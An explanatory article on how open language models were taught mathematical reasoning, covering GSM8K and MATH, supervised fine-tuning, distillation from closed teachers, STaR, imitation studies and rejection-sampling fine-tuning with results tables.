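# Teaching open models to reason like closed frontier models: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Reinforced Evol-Instruct and distillation

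## How mathematical reasoning is measured and taught to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train the network on a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. With an open model, such as Meta's LLaMA family (February 2023), the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, so that anyone can download the model and train it further. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), the developer keeps the weights private and offers a service that returns only text.

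Since 2022, researchers have tried to make smaller open models match closed frontier models at mathematical reasoning, mostly by training them on worked solutions. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many solutions to each problem, and researchers keep those that reach the right answer. In distillation, a stronger model supplies the solutions.

### Two sets of problems

GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is the easier of the two standard problem sets. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with 7,473 for training and the rest for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, paraphrased here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the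 solver must find how many each person eats. The written solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellows, or two marbles of different colours. There are six ways to pick two colours out of four, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty lies in seeing how to split the pairs into cases.

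Six university students each tried 20 MATH problems by hand in an hour. The one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Extrapolating from the effect of model size alone, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (weights) to reach 40%. But by 2022 Google's Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model with extra training on mathematical text, had reached 33.6%, and 50.3% when its answer was chosen by a vote over many attempts, according to a comparison in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Training data, as well as size, evidently mattered a great deal.

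### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics became the test bed largely because a short program can mark the answers, whereas legal arguments and essays have no answer key. Every MATH solution puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The program extracts that answer, standardizes its format so that 0.5 and 1/2, for instance, count as the same, and compares it with the answer key. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, so they are even simpler to check. The same check can filter training data. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used MATH and a set of programming tasks for its self-training experiments because an answer key or a suite of test cases can mark any number of machine-written solutions right or wrong without a human reader.

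The check covers only the final answer, so it accepts the solutions Cobbe and colleagues warned about, which reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. These may be fairly rare on easy problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. That is a small sample from one model, and the rate may be higher on harder problems. A benchmark score also loses meaning if the test questions have leaked into the training text, a worry that grew from 2024.

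### Reasoning traces

The solutions to the cookie and marble problems are examples of a reasoning trace, the written steps that come before a final answer. Wei and colleagues called it a chain of thought and showed that a large model would produce one without further training. They used few-shot prompting, placing eight questions with worked solutions before a new question, and the model wrote out its own steps in the same way. On GSM8K, including worked solutions more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM is another Google family) compared with examples that gave only the answers.

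Writing out steps helps a language model answer correctly, but the content of the steps matters, and they have to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text helps merely by giving the network more computation before it answers. They had the models write a row of dots instead of steps, and accuracy was about the same as when the models gave only the answer. It was also about the same when the steps came after the answer.

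Prompting with worked solutions helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and sometimes did worse than when prompted with bare answers. Training on worked solutions, however, did help a small model. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems, against 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that their models did slightly better when trained on full solutions but worse when they had to write a solution before answering, presumably because the steps were so often wrong that they led to wrong answers.

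### Supervised fine-tuning

The standard way to train a model on worked solutions is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It continues the task of pretraining, predicting the next token, on a small set of chosen examples. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the solution, the loss for one example is the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

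where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token, given the question and the solution so far. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of this sum over all examples. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so most of the pressure falls on tokens the model did not expect. The tokens of the question usually add nothing, because the model has only to learn to answer.

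The SFT loss formula does not take correctness into account. A wrong digit in the answer and an unusual synonym add the same amount to the loss if the model assigned them the same low probability, and a flawed solution affects the weights as strongly as a sound one. All quality control therefore has to happen when choosing the examples.

### Two forms of distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and used it to compress large networks into small ones that take less computation to run. The student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities as well as from the correct labels. A teacher might give a picture of a BMW only a small probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still far higher than its probability of being a carrot.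 The student can learn from such ratios how the teacher generalises. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

For text, the teacher has a list of probabilities at every position. Writing $q(k)$ for the probability it gives to token $k$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

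where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to "dozen", 0.3 to "batches" and 0.1 to everything else. The student then learns that "batches" would also have been reasonable. If it has only the teacher's text, in which the word "dozen" happens to stand, then $q$ becomes 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The inner sum shrinks to a single term and the loss becomes the SFT loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Distillation from text is thus ordinary fine-tuning on solutions that a machine has written.

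A closed service normally permits only this second form. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, and both models must cut text into the same tokens so that the two lists line up. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the strongest closed teachers usually provide neither. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as teachers that a student can learn from only through text. *SODA* (2026) treats fine-tuning on such text as the standard baseline for closed teachers.

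Training a student on a teacher's text may work as well as matching the teacher's word probabilities, or better. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared the two methods on machine translation, using a teacher whose probabilities were available. Training on the teacher's translations worked better than matching its probabilities from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. Translations are short and fairly constrained, so the result may not carry over to long mathematical solutions. A drawback specific to training on text is that the student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its mathematics.

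### Counting correct answers

A model that picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities will write a different solution each time, and three scores deal with this in different ways. Pass@1 is the share of questions that the model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For maj@k the model makes k attempts, the most common final answer wins, and the score is the share of questions on which that answer is right. (Some papers write maj1@k, and call pass@1 simply accuracy.)

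Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of two questions. On the cookie problem, whose answer is 6, it gives 6, 6, 8, 6 and 96. On the marble problem, whose answer is 7, it gives 6, 7, 6, 10 and 6. Three of the five cookie attempts and one of the five marble attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 40% on average. The most common answer is right for the cookie problem and wrong for the marble problem, so maj@5 is 50%. Each question has at least one correct attempt, so pass@5 is 100%.

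To estimate pass@k with less noise, researchers draw more than k samples. If c of n samples are correct, the chance that a random choice of k contains a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For the marble problem, with n = 5, c = 1 and k = 2, this gives 1 − 6/10, or 40%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimator for programming problems. The paper's model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% within a hundred samples.

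Majority voting needs no answer key, so it works on new questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it with 40 samples per question to raise PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Pass@k, by contrast, needs an answer key because it measures whether any of a model's k attempts is correct. Researchers still dispute how much this reveals about the model's ability.

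### The gap in mid-2023

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected the GSM8K scores of the time. The scores below are all for a single attempt.

| Model | Access | Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | prompted with 5 examples | 92.0% |
| PaLM 2 | closed | prompted with 8 examples | 80.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | open | prompted with 8 examples | 50.9% |
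| LLaMA-7B | open | prompted with 8 examples | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | open | SFT on the GSM8K training set | 35.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that part of the GSM8K training set was included in the model's pretraining. Its 92.0% therefore belongs somewhere between a prompted and a fine-tuned score. Model size also affects scores, so openness alone does not explain the gap. The largest LLaMA model scored 40 points higher than the smallest, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. Still, LLaMA-7B scored 56 points below GPT-4 even after training on every solution in the GSM8K training set.

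More solutions of the same kind would have helped, but Cobbe and colleagues had estimated from their experiments that even a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%, or some 750,000 problems with written solutions. Researchers therefore became interested in having machines write them. The gap has since closed, at least on this benchmark. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score above 95% when they write out their steps, which leaves little room for any model to be ahead.

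Machine-written solutions can come from a stronger teacher or from the student itself, and either kind can be filtered with an answer key. A teacher can solve problems that the student cannot, but training then requires access to the teacher, and the student may pick up the teacher's habits. The student's own solutions use wording to which it already assigns high probability, which Singh and colleagues suspect makes them easier to learn from. But the student's ability limits which problems these solutions cover, because a problem adds no example to the training set if all k attempts fail.

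## First attempts, 2022 to mid-2023: learning from correct guesses and copying a teacher

A model can produce a training example even from a problem it fails, if it is given the correct answer and works backwards to a solution. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea in one of the first self-training methods for reasoning. It trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The method needs a large set of questions with answers, but only about ten worked solutions written by people.

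### The STaR loop

Each round runs as follows.

1. The researchers put the worked solutions in a prompt, and the model writes a solution and a final answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new solution. The program keeps it if it ends in the correct answer. It then removes the hint, so that the training example looks as if the model had found the solution unaided.
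4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on both sets of solutions. They go back to the original every time to limit overfitting.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round, and the loop continues until the score stops rising.

One hint is for a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct among five choices, and the solution then explains that a shopper would have groceries in a cart at that point.

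Without the hints, the loop approximates a standard method from reinforcement learning. Let $J$ be the number of training questions the model can expect to answer correctly. Write $p_\theta(s \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model writes solution $s$ to question $x_i$, and let $R_i(s)$ be 1 if that solution ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not. The direction in which to move the weights so as to raise $J$ is then

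$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \sum_s R_i(s)\, p_\theta(s \mid x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s \mid x_i),$$

where the inner sum runs over every solution the model could write.

Wrong solutions have $R_i(s) = 0$, so they drop out of the sum, just as the filter removes them. The remaining terms are the gradient of the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the correct solutions, with the sign reversed. STaR simplifies this further by using the model's most probable solution to each question instead of random samples, and by training for several steps on the same batch.

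The table gives the scores of GPT-J on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| prompted with worked solutions | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. STaR also improved GPT-J's addition of numbers with up to five digits. When prompted, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. This rose to 32% after one round of training with hints. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of all the sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. Without hints, the model learned to add numbers of one length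 at a time, and made little progress on three-digit sums until it had mastered two-digit ones.

On GSM8K, STaR tripled the prompted score, but only to about half of the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached with another 6-billion-parameter model and human-written solutions. The final training set covered just 28.7% of the training problems, and hints accounted for only half a percentage point of that. Giving a weak model the correct answer evidently does little to help it find the steps that lead there. The hints may not even have caused the final 0.6-point gain in test score, which amounts to about eight questions and came after ten extra rounds of training.

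### Where the loop fails

STaR can improve a model only if the model already solves some problems. It could not improve GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

Lucky answers cause trouble too. On a yes-or-no question, half of all blind guesses pass the filter, and the model then trains on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to remove bad reasoning in such cases. They also tried to cover more problems by sampling solutions more randomly, which made the models worse. More solutions reached the correct answer through wrong steps, and on addition the written working drifted into nonsense. (Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would rely on random sampling in 2023, with a stronger base model.)

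*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) used both the filter and the hints to train Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two responses people would prefer. Accuracy was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after training on the model's own filtered reasoning. Training on reasoning written with the answer as a hint made the model much more accurate on comparisons like those in the training set, but less accurate on a separate benchmark than it was before training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that reasoning written with the answer in view differs from what the model writes on its own, and that this mismatch lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

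Lucky guesses are less of a problem in mathematics, because a blind guess is rarely right. Hints are still risky there, and Singh and colleagues later left them out of their self-training because hints led to more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

### Solutions from a larger teacher

A larger model can solve many of the problems that defeat the student, so it needs no hints. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the teacher on 12 reasoning tasks. Their prompt contained no worked examples, only the question and the phrase "Let's think step by step". They threw out solutions with wrong final answers, as in STaR, and fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. The main students were small GPT-3 models that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune through its service,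 but open GPT-2 and T5 models showed similar trends. (T5 is an older family from Google.)

On MultiArith, a set of short, easy arithmetic word problems, the largest student scored 33.3% when fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions, compared with 10.0% when prompted with worked solutions and 15.0% when fine-tuned on answers only. Ho and colleagues then had the teacher write 64 randomly sampled solutions to each training question, and the score rose to 53.3%. The same change raised the student's score on SVAMP, another set of word problems, from 12.7% to 30.3%. They attributed these gains to the variety of the reasoning and wording. The change required running the teacher for longer, but no new questions.

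On GSM8K, however, the student reached 6.75%, hardly more than the 6.14% it got from training on answers alone. The teacher solved only 40.3% of GSM8K, so the filter presumably removed more than half of the training problems, especially the hardest ones. Ho and colleagues did not sample several solutions per question on GSM8K because it would have cost too much.

The student outperformed its teacher on a few simple tasks. On one, working out whether a coin still shows heads after a series of people have flipped it or left it alone, the student scored 98.7% against the teacher's 92.7%. This is possible because the filter removes the teacher's wrong answers from the student's training data. But many of these datasets reuse the same sentence templates in training and test questions, so the tests are easier than they look. When Ho and colleagues used different templates for training and testing,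 the students retained meaningful ability.

The filter let through many solutions with faulty reasoning. On a task about working out dates, 27.6% of the teacher's correct answers came with reasoning that contained errors, far more than the two in 50 that Wei and colleagues had found on GSM8K, perhaps because the date questions are multiple choice. Removing the faulty solutions did not clearly help, and Ho and colleagues concluded that training on a larger set with some errors may work as well as training on a smaller clean one.

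A bigger student learned more from GSM8K. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) reports that the accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter T5 rose from 8.11% to 21.99% after fine-tuning on solutions by the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and to 18.42% with solutions by GPT-3. Ho and colleagues likewise found that better teachers produced better students, but this does not always hold. Mahan and colleagues' judge scored 62.6% when trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning, about five points below the same model trained on its own reasoning.

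### What the student loses

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, studied how the training affects the student's other abilities. They started from the idea that a very large model spreads its capacity over many tasks, while a small model has less capacity but might do fairly well at one task if all its capacity went there. They trained T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters on solutions by GPT-3.5, and the students gained about 9 to 13 points on GSM8K.

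They also tested the students on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, most of which have nothing to do with school mathematics. When the students had to write out their steps, their accuracy fell to about zero. GSM8K scores alone would not have revealed this drop. The trade may be worthwhile for someone who wants a cheap model for word problems, but such a student can't replace its teacher as a general reasoner.

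### The False Promise study

By the spring of 2023 many developers were looking for that substitute. They had trained Alpaca, Vicuna and other open chatbots on text from OpenAI's models, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). They distinguished broad imitation, which means copying everything a closed model can do, from narrow imitation of one skill. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT's answers from the web. Their main source was ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with the chatbot. It supplied about 50,000 dialogues after filtering. They added about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from public Discord channels. They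 trained student models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

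Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions like those people type into a search engine). On all three benchmarks, however, the students did no better than their base models or did worse, and training on more ChatGPT text did not help. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Using a larger base model did raise scores steadily.

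The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before this training, and the student trained on the most text did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a prompt asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The student's answer follows ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is entirely wrong, which a crowd worker without specialist knowledge would have had trouble noticing.

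Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning is a light adjustment that helps it use them. They argued that a small amount of text copied from a stronger model therefore cannot close a large gap in ability, and that open developers should put their effort into better base models.

Their own experiment on narrow imitation was much more encouraging. They took ten questions with answers from the validation set of Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 similar ones, showing it five examples at a time. Training on these short questions raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Training on tens of thousands of conversations had not narrowed that gap. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 17% to 22% with the new questions.

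Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format. The ten seed questions came from the benchmark, so the training examples closely resembled the test, including its answers of just a few words. Probably few of the 6,000 facts came up again in the test questions, so the student probably learned to answer briefly from what it already knew, which would fit the authors' view of fine-tuning.

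### Whether the pessimism applied to mathematics

None of the three benchmarks was a dedicated mathematics test, and the broad training data contained little mathematics. When Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand, they used categories for coding, brainstorming and summarisation but none for mathematics. They found that imitation improves the skills the training data covers, so the study gives little reason to expect a student trained on thousands of worked solutions to fail.

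Within weeks, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly. It fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a dozen datasets and measured both the model's GSM8K score and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | GSM8K | Preferred to Davinci-003 |
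|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 14.5% | not tested |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 9.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Davinci-003 and GPT-4 | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | various chatbots | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| worked solutions to reasoning tasks | people | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| mixture of human and machine data | both | 40.5% | 56.5% |

All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 test questions. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the larger ones are clear enough. Training on the worked solutions nearly tripled the GSM8K score, yet GPT-4 almost never preferred the resulting answers. Training on GPT4-Alpaca produced answers that GPT-4 often preferred but barely changed the GSM8K score. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on datasets with few written-out steps makes a model lose some of its step-by-step reasoning ability.

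The ShareGPT results are harder to reconcile with the pessimistic account. Training on text from the same website did not improve scores for Gudibande and colleagues, but here it almost doubled the GSM8K score and raised MMLU from 42.3% to 49.3%. The MMLU gain may come from a difference in method, because Wang and colleagues gave the model no example questions, and training on conversations could simply have taught it to answer questions without them. That explanation works less well for GSM8K, where the prompt included eight worked examples. Wang and colleagues replied to the False Promise study that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

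Learning mathematics from the worked solutions did not damage the model's other reasoning either. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose slightly, from 39.3% to 41.9%, whereas the scores of Fu and colleagues' T5 students had collapsed. Either the variety of tasks in the solutions or the newer base model could explain the difference.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) later separated style from mathematical ability more cleanly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 carefully chosen chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The first scored 14.7% on the GSM8K test and the second 46.5%. When asked which answers to the test questions were better, GPT-4o chose the chat model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. Style misled the judge, as in the False Promise result, but here it led the judge to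 reject the model that was better at mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of roughly 7,500. Fine-tuning on mathematics therefore teaches more than how to format an answer. Researchers still disagree about whether it creates ability or makes better use of what pretraining supplied, partly because, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out, both sides have defined their terms loosely.

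The scores of 40.0% and 46.5% came from training on solutions written by people, so they show that narrow data works but not how well a teacher model's text can replace human-written solutions. The T5 experiments had already partly answered that question, since training on machine-written solutions raised GSM8K scores by around 10 points or more. In mathematics, researchers can also filter out many of the teacher's mistakes by checking its answers against an answer key, which is impossible with ShareGPT dialogues.

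The base model mattered in mathematics too, as Gudibande and colleagues had argued. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B on the same mixture of human and machine data. LLaMA-13B scored 40.5% on GSM8K, while LLaMA-2-13B, which had been pretrained on twice as much text, scored 53.0%. ChatGPT scored 76.0%. The mixture helped stronger models less, adding 26 points to LLaMA-13B's score but only 9 to that of the 65-billion-parameter version.

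None of these experiments trained a LLaMA model on many checked solutions to each GSM8K problem, although training on 64 solutions per question had added about 20 points on MultiArith. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did this in August 2023, using solutions that the student model had generated itself.

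## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, August 2023

A good student can solve hundreds of school word problems in a day, but inventing that many varied new ones is much harder. Yuan and colleagues, a group at Alibaba, therefore left the questions of GSM8K as they were and collected more solutions to each. They called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). (Other authors use the same abbreviation for reinforcement fine-tuning, which is a different method.)

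The researchers had first tried two other ways of getting more training data out of LLaMA-7B. In the first, a model wrote a new question to fit each wrong solution. For example, one solution used an increase of 15% instead of 150%, so it would have been correct for a question with a 15% increase. Adding these questions to the training set lowered the score, partly because many did not match their solutions. In the second, the model learned to revise its first attempts. The simplest version raised the score from 35.90% to 36.09%, a gain of two or three questions on a test of 1,319.

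### The procedure

RFT takes six steps.

1. Fine-tune the base model on the 7,473 GSM8K training questions and their human-written solutions.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training question, sampling at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Discard every solution with a wrong final answer. Recompute the calculations in the rest with Python, and discard any solution that contains a mistake.
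4. Group the remaining solutions to each question by their list of equations, and keep one from each group.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions.
6. Fine-tune the original base model on the enlarged set.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws that token with probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

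A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The solutions still vary, but the model rarely picks a very unlikely token.

The grouping in step 4 is possible because GSM8K's human-written solutions put each calculation in double angle brackets, and a model fine-tuned on them does the same. A program collects the bracketed equations, removes the spaces and joins them into one string. Two solutions are duplicates only if their strings match exactly, so 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 count as different, as do the same equations in a different order. Yuan and colleagues chose exact matching because a model that sees only one order has trouble learning that the order can change. Among duplicates, the program selects the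 solution whose wording differs most from the others it has kept, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another.

Unlike STaR, RFT uses random samples, gives no hints, and runs only once, although later methods repeat the cycle. If all 100 attempts at a question fail, the question stays in the training set with its human-written solution.

### One problem, six solutions

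In an invented problem, a stall has 20 red balloons and 20 blue ones. A quarter of the blue balloons burst, and then 5 balloons blow away. How many are left? The answer is 30. Suppose the model writes the following six solutions, in this order.

| | Reasoning | Equations | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | subtracts the burst balloons from the total, then those that blew away | 20/4=5, 20+20=40, 40−5=35, 35−5=30 | 30 | kept |
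| B | the same as A in other words | the same as A | 30 | dropped as a duplicate |
| C | counts the surviving blue balloons first, then adds the red | 20/4=5, 20−5=15, 20+15=35, 35−5=30 | 30 | kept |
| D | forgets the balloons that blew away | 20/4=5, 20+20=40, 40−5=35 | 35 | dropped for its answer |
| E | follows A but makes two slips that cancel out | 20/4=4, 20+20=40, 40−4=36, 36−5=30 | 30 | dropped for its arithmetic |
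| F | takes a quarter of all the balloons and forgets those that blew away | 20+20=40, 40/4=10, 40−10=30 | 30 | kept |

Solutions A, C and F join the training set. A and C show two valid ways to organise the calculation. F contains two misreadings of the problem and reaches 30 by coincidence, but its arithmetic is correct and no other solution has the same equations, so the procedure cannot remove it.

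### Results by model

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model solved in one attempt. The last column gives the average number of distinct lists of equations per training question in the model's own samples.

| Model | SFT | RFT on own samples | RFT on samples from four models | RFT on samples from five models | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
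| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 2.78 |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.3 | not tested | 59.0 | 59.7 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 63.2 | not tested | 62.3 | 64.8 | not tested |

The models in the first four rows each gained 5 or 6 points from training on their own samples. Their samples made up the four-model pool, and the larger pool added samples from LLaMA-33B. After training on the four-model pool, LLaMA-7B solved 49.3% of the questions in a single attempt. After ordinary SFT, it had needed a majority vote over 100 attempts to reach 48.7%, so RFT greatly reduces the compute needed to answer questions at that level of accuracy. On a test of this size, a difference of one or two points can easily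 be chance.

LLaMA-33B gained nothing from its own samples, and its score fell by 0.1 points, or one question. Its samples were mostly correct but lacked variety. On average, 88.7 of its 100 attempts at a training question were correct, against 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but they contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, about half as many as the smaller models produced. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the larger model had memorised the human-written solutions during the first fine-tuning and mostly repeated them. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 4.77 distinct solutions per question, though slightly fewer attempts were correct. They suspected that some setting would make RFT work at this size, but sampling from the 33B model was too slow for a proper search.

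They also tested RFT without the deduplication in step 4. Keeping every correct solution produced about 400,000 training examples instead of 47,000. With the larger set, three of the four smaller models did 0.8 to 2.2 points worse, and the fourth, LLaMA-7B, did 1.9 points better. Repeats of the same calculation therefore add little, and they make training much slower. Yuan and colleagues considered the number of distinct solutions the main factor in how well RFT works.

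Their detailed results support this only in part. Increasing the samples per question from 12 to 100 raised LLaMA-7B's distinct solutions per question from 2.20 to 5.25, but its score only from 41.6% to 41.7%. The four-model pool, however, had 12.84 distinct solutions per question and raised the score by another 7.6 points. Yuan and colleagues had observed that solutions from a single model may differ in their equations while following similar logic, which could explain the pattern. If it does, counting distinct equation lists is a fairly crude way to measure variety.

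### Help from larger siblings

People wrote the original solutions for RFT and Meta's open models wrote the rest, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the experiment without buying text from a closed service. Earlier experiments by Ho, Fu and their colleagues had depended on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 as the teacher.

Only 5.8 points of LLaMA-7B's 13.4-point gain over SFT, which brought it to 49.3%, came from its own samples. The rest came from pooling them with samples from three other models, all better at GSM8K. Two of these were nearly twice its size, and the third, LLaMA-2-7B, was the same size but had much more pretraining. The pooled result is therefore partly distillation, with related open models as the teachers.

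The other rows of the table fit this reading. Moving from own samples to the four-model pool added 7.6 points for LLaMA-7B, the weakest member, and only 0.6 for LLaMA-2-13B, the strongest, which had no better model to learn from. But LLaMA-33B gained 2 points from the same pool even though all four contributors were weaker than it, so variety must have helped too, unless that gain is noise. Weaker models also tend to gain more from any extra data. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the pool with 400 samples per question from LLaMA-7B alone, which would be a fair test. Going from 50 to 100 samples raised LLaMA-7B's number of distinct solutions per question by a third. If two more doublings each did the same, 400 samples would give about nine, fewer than the pool's 12.84.

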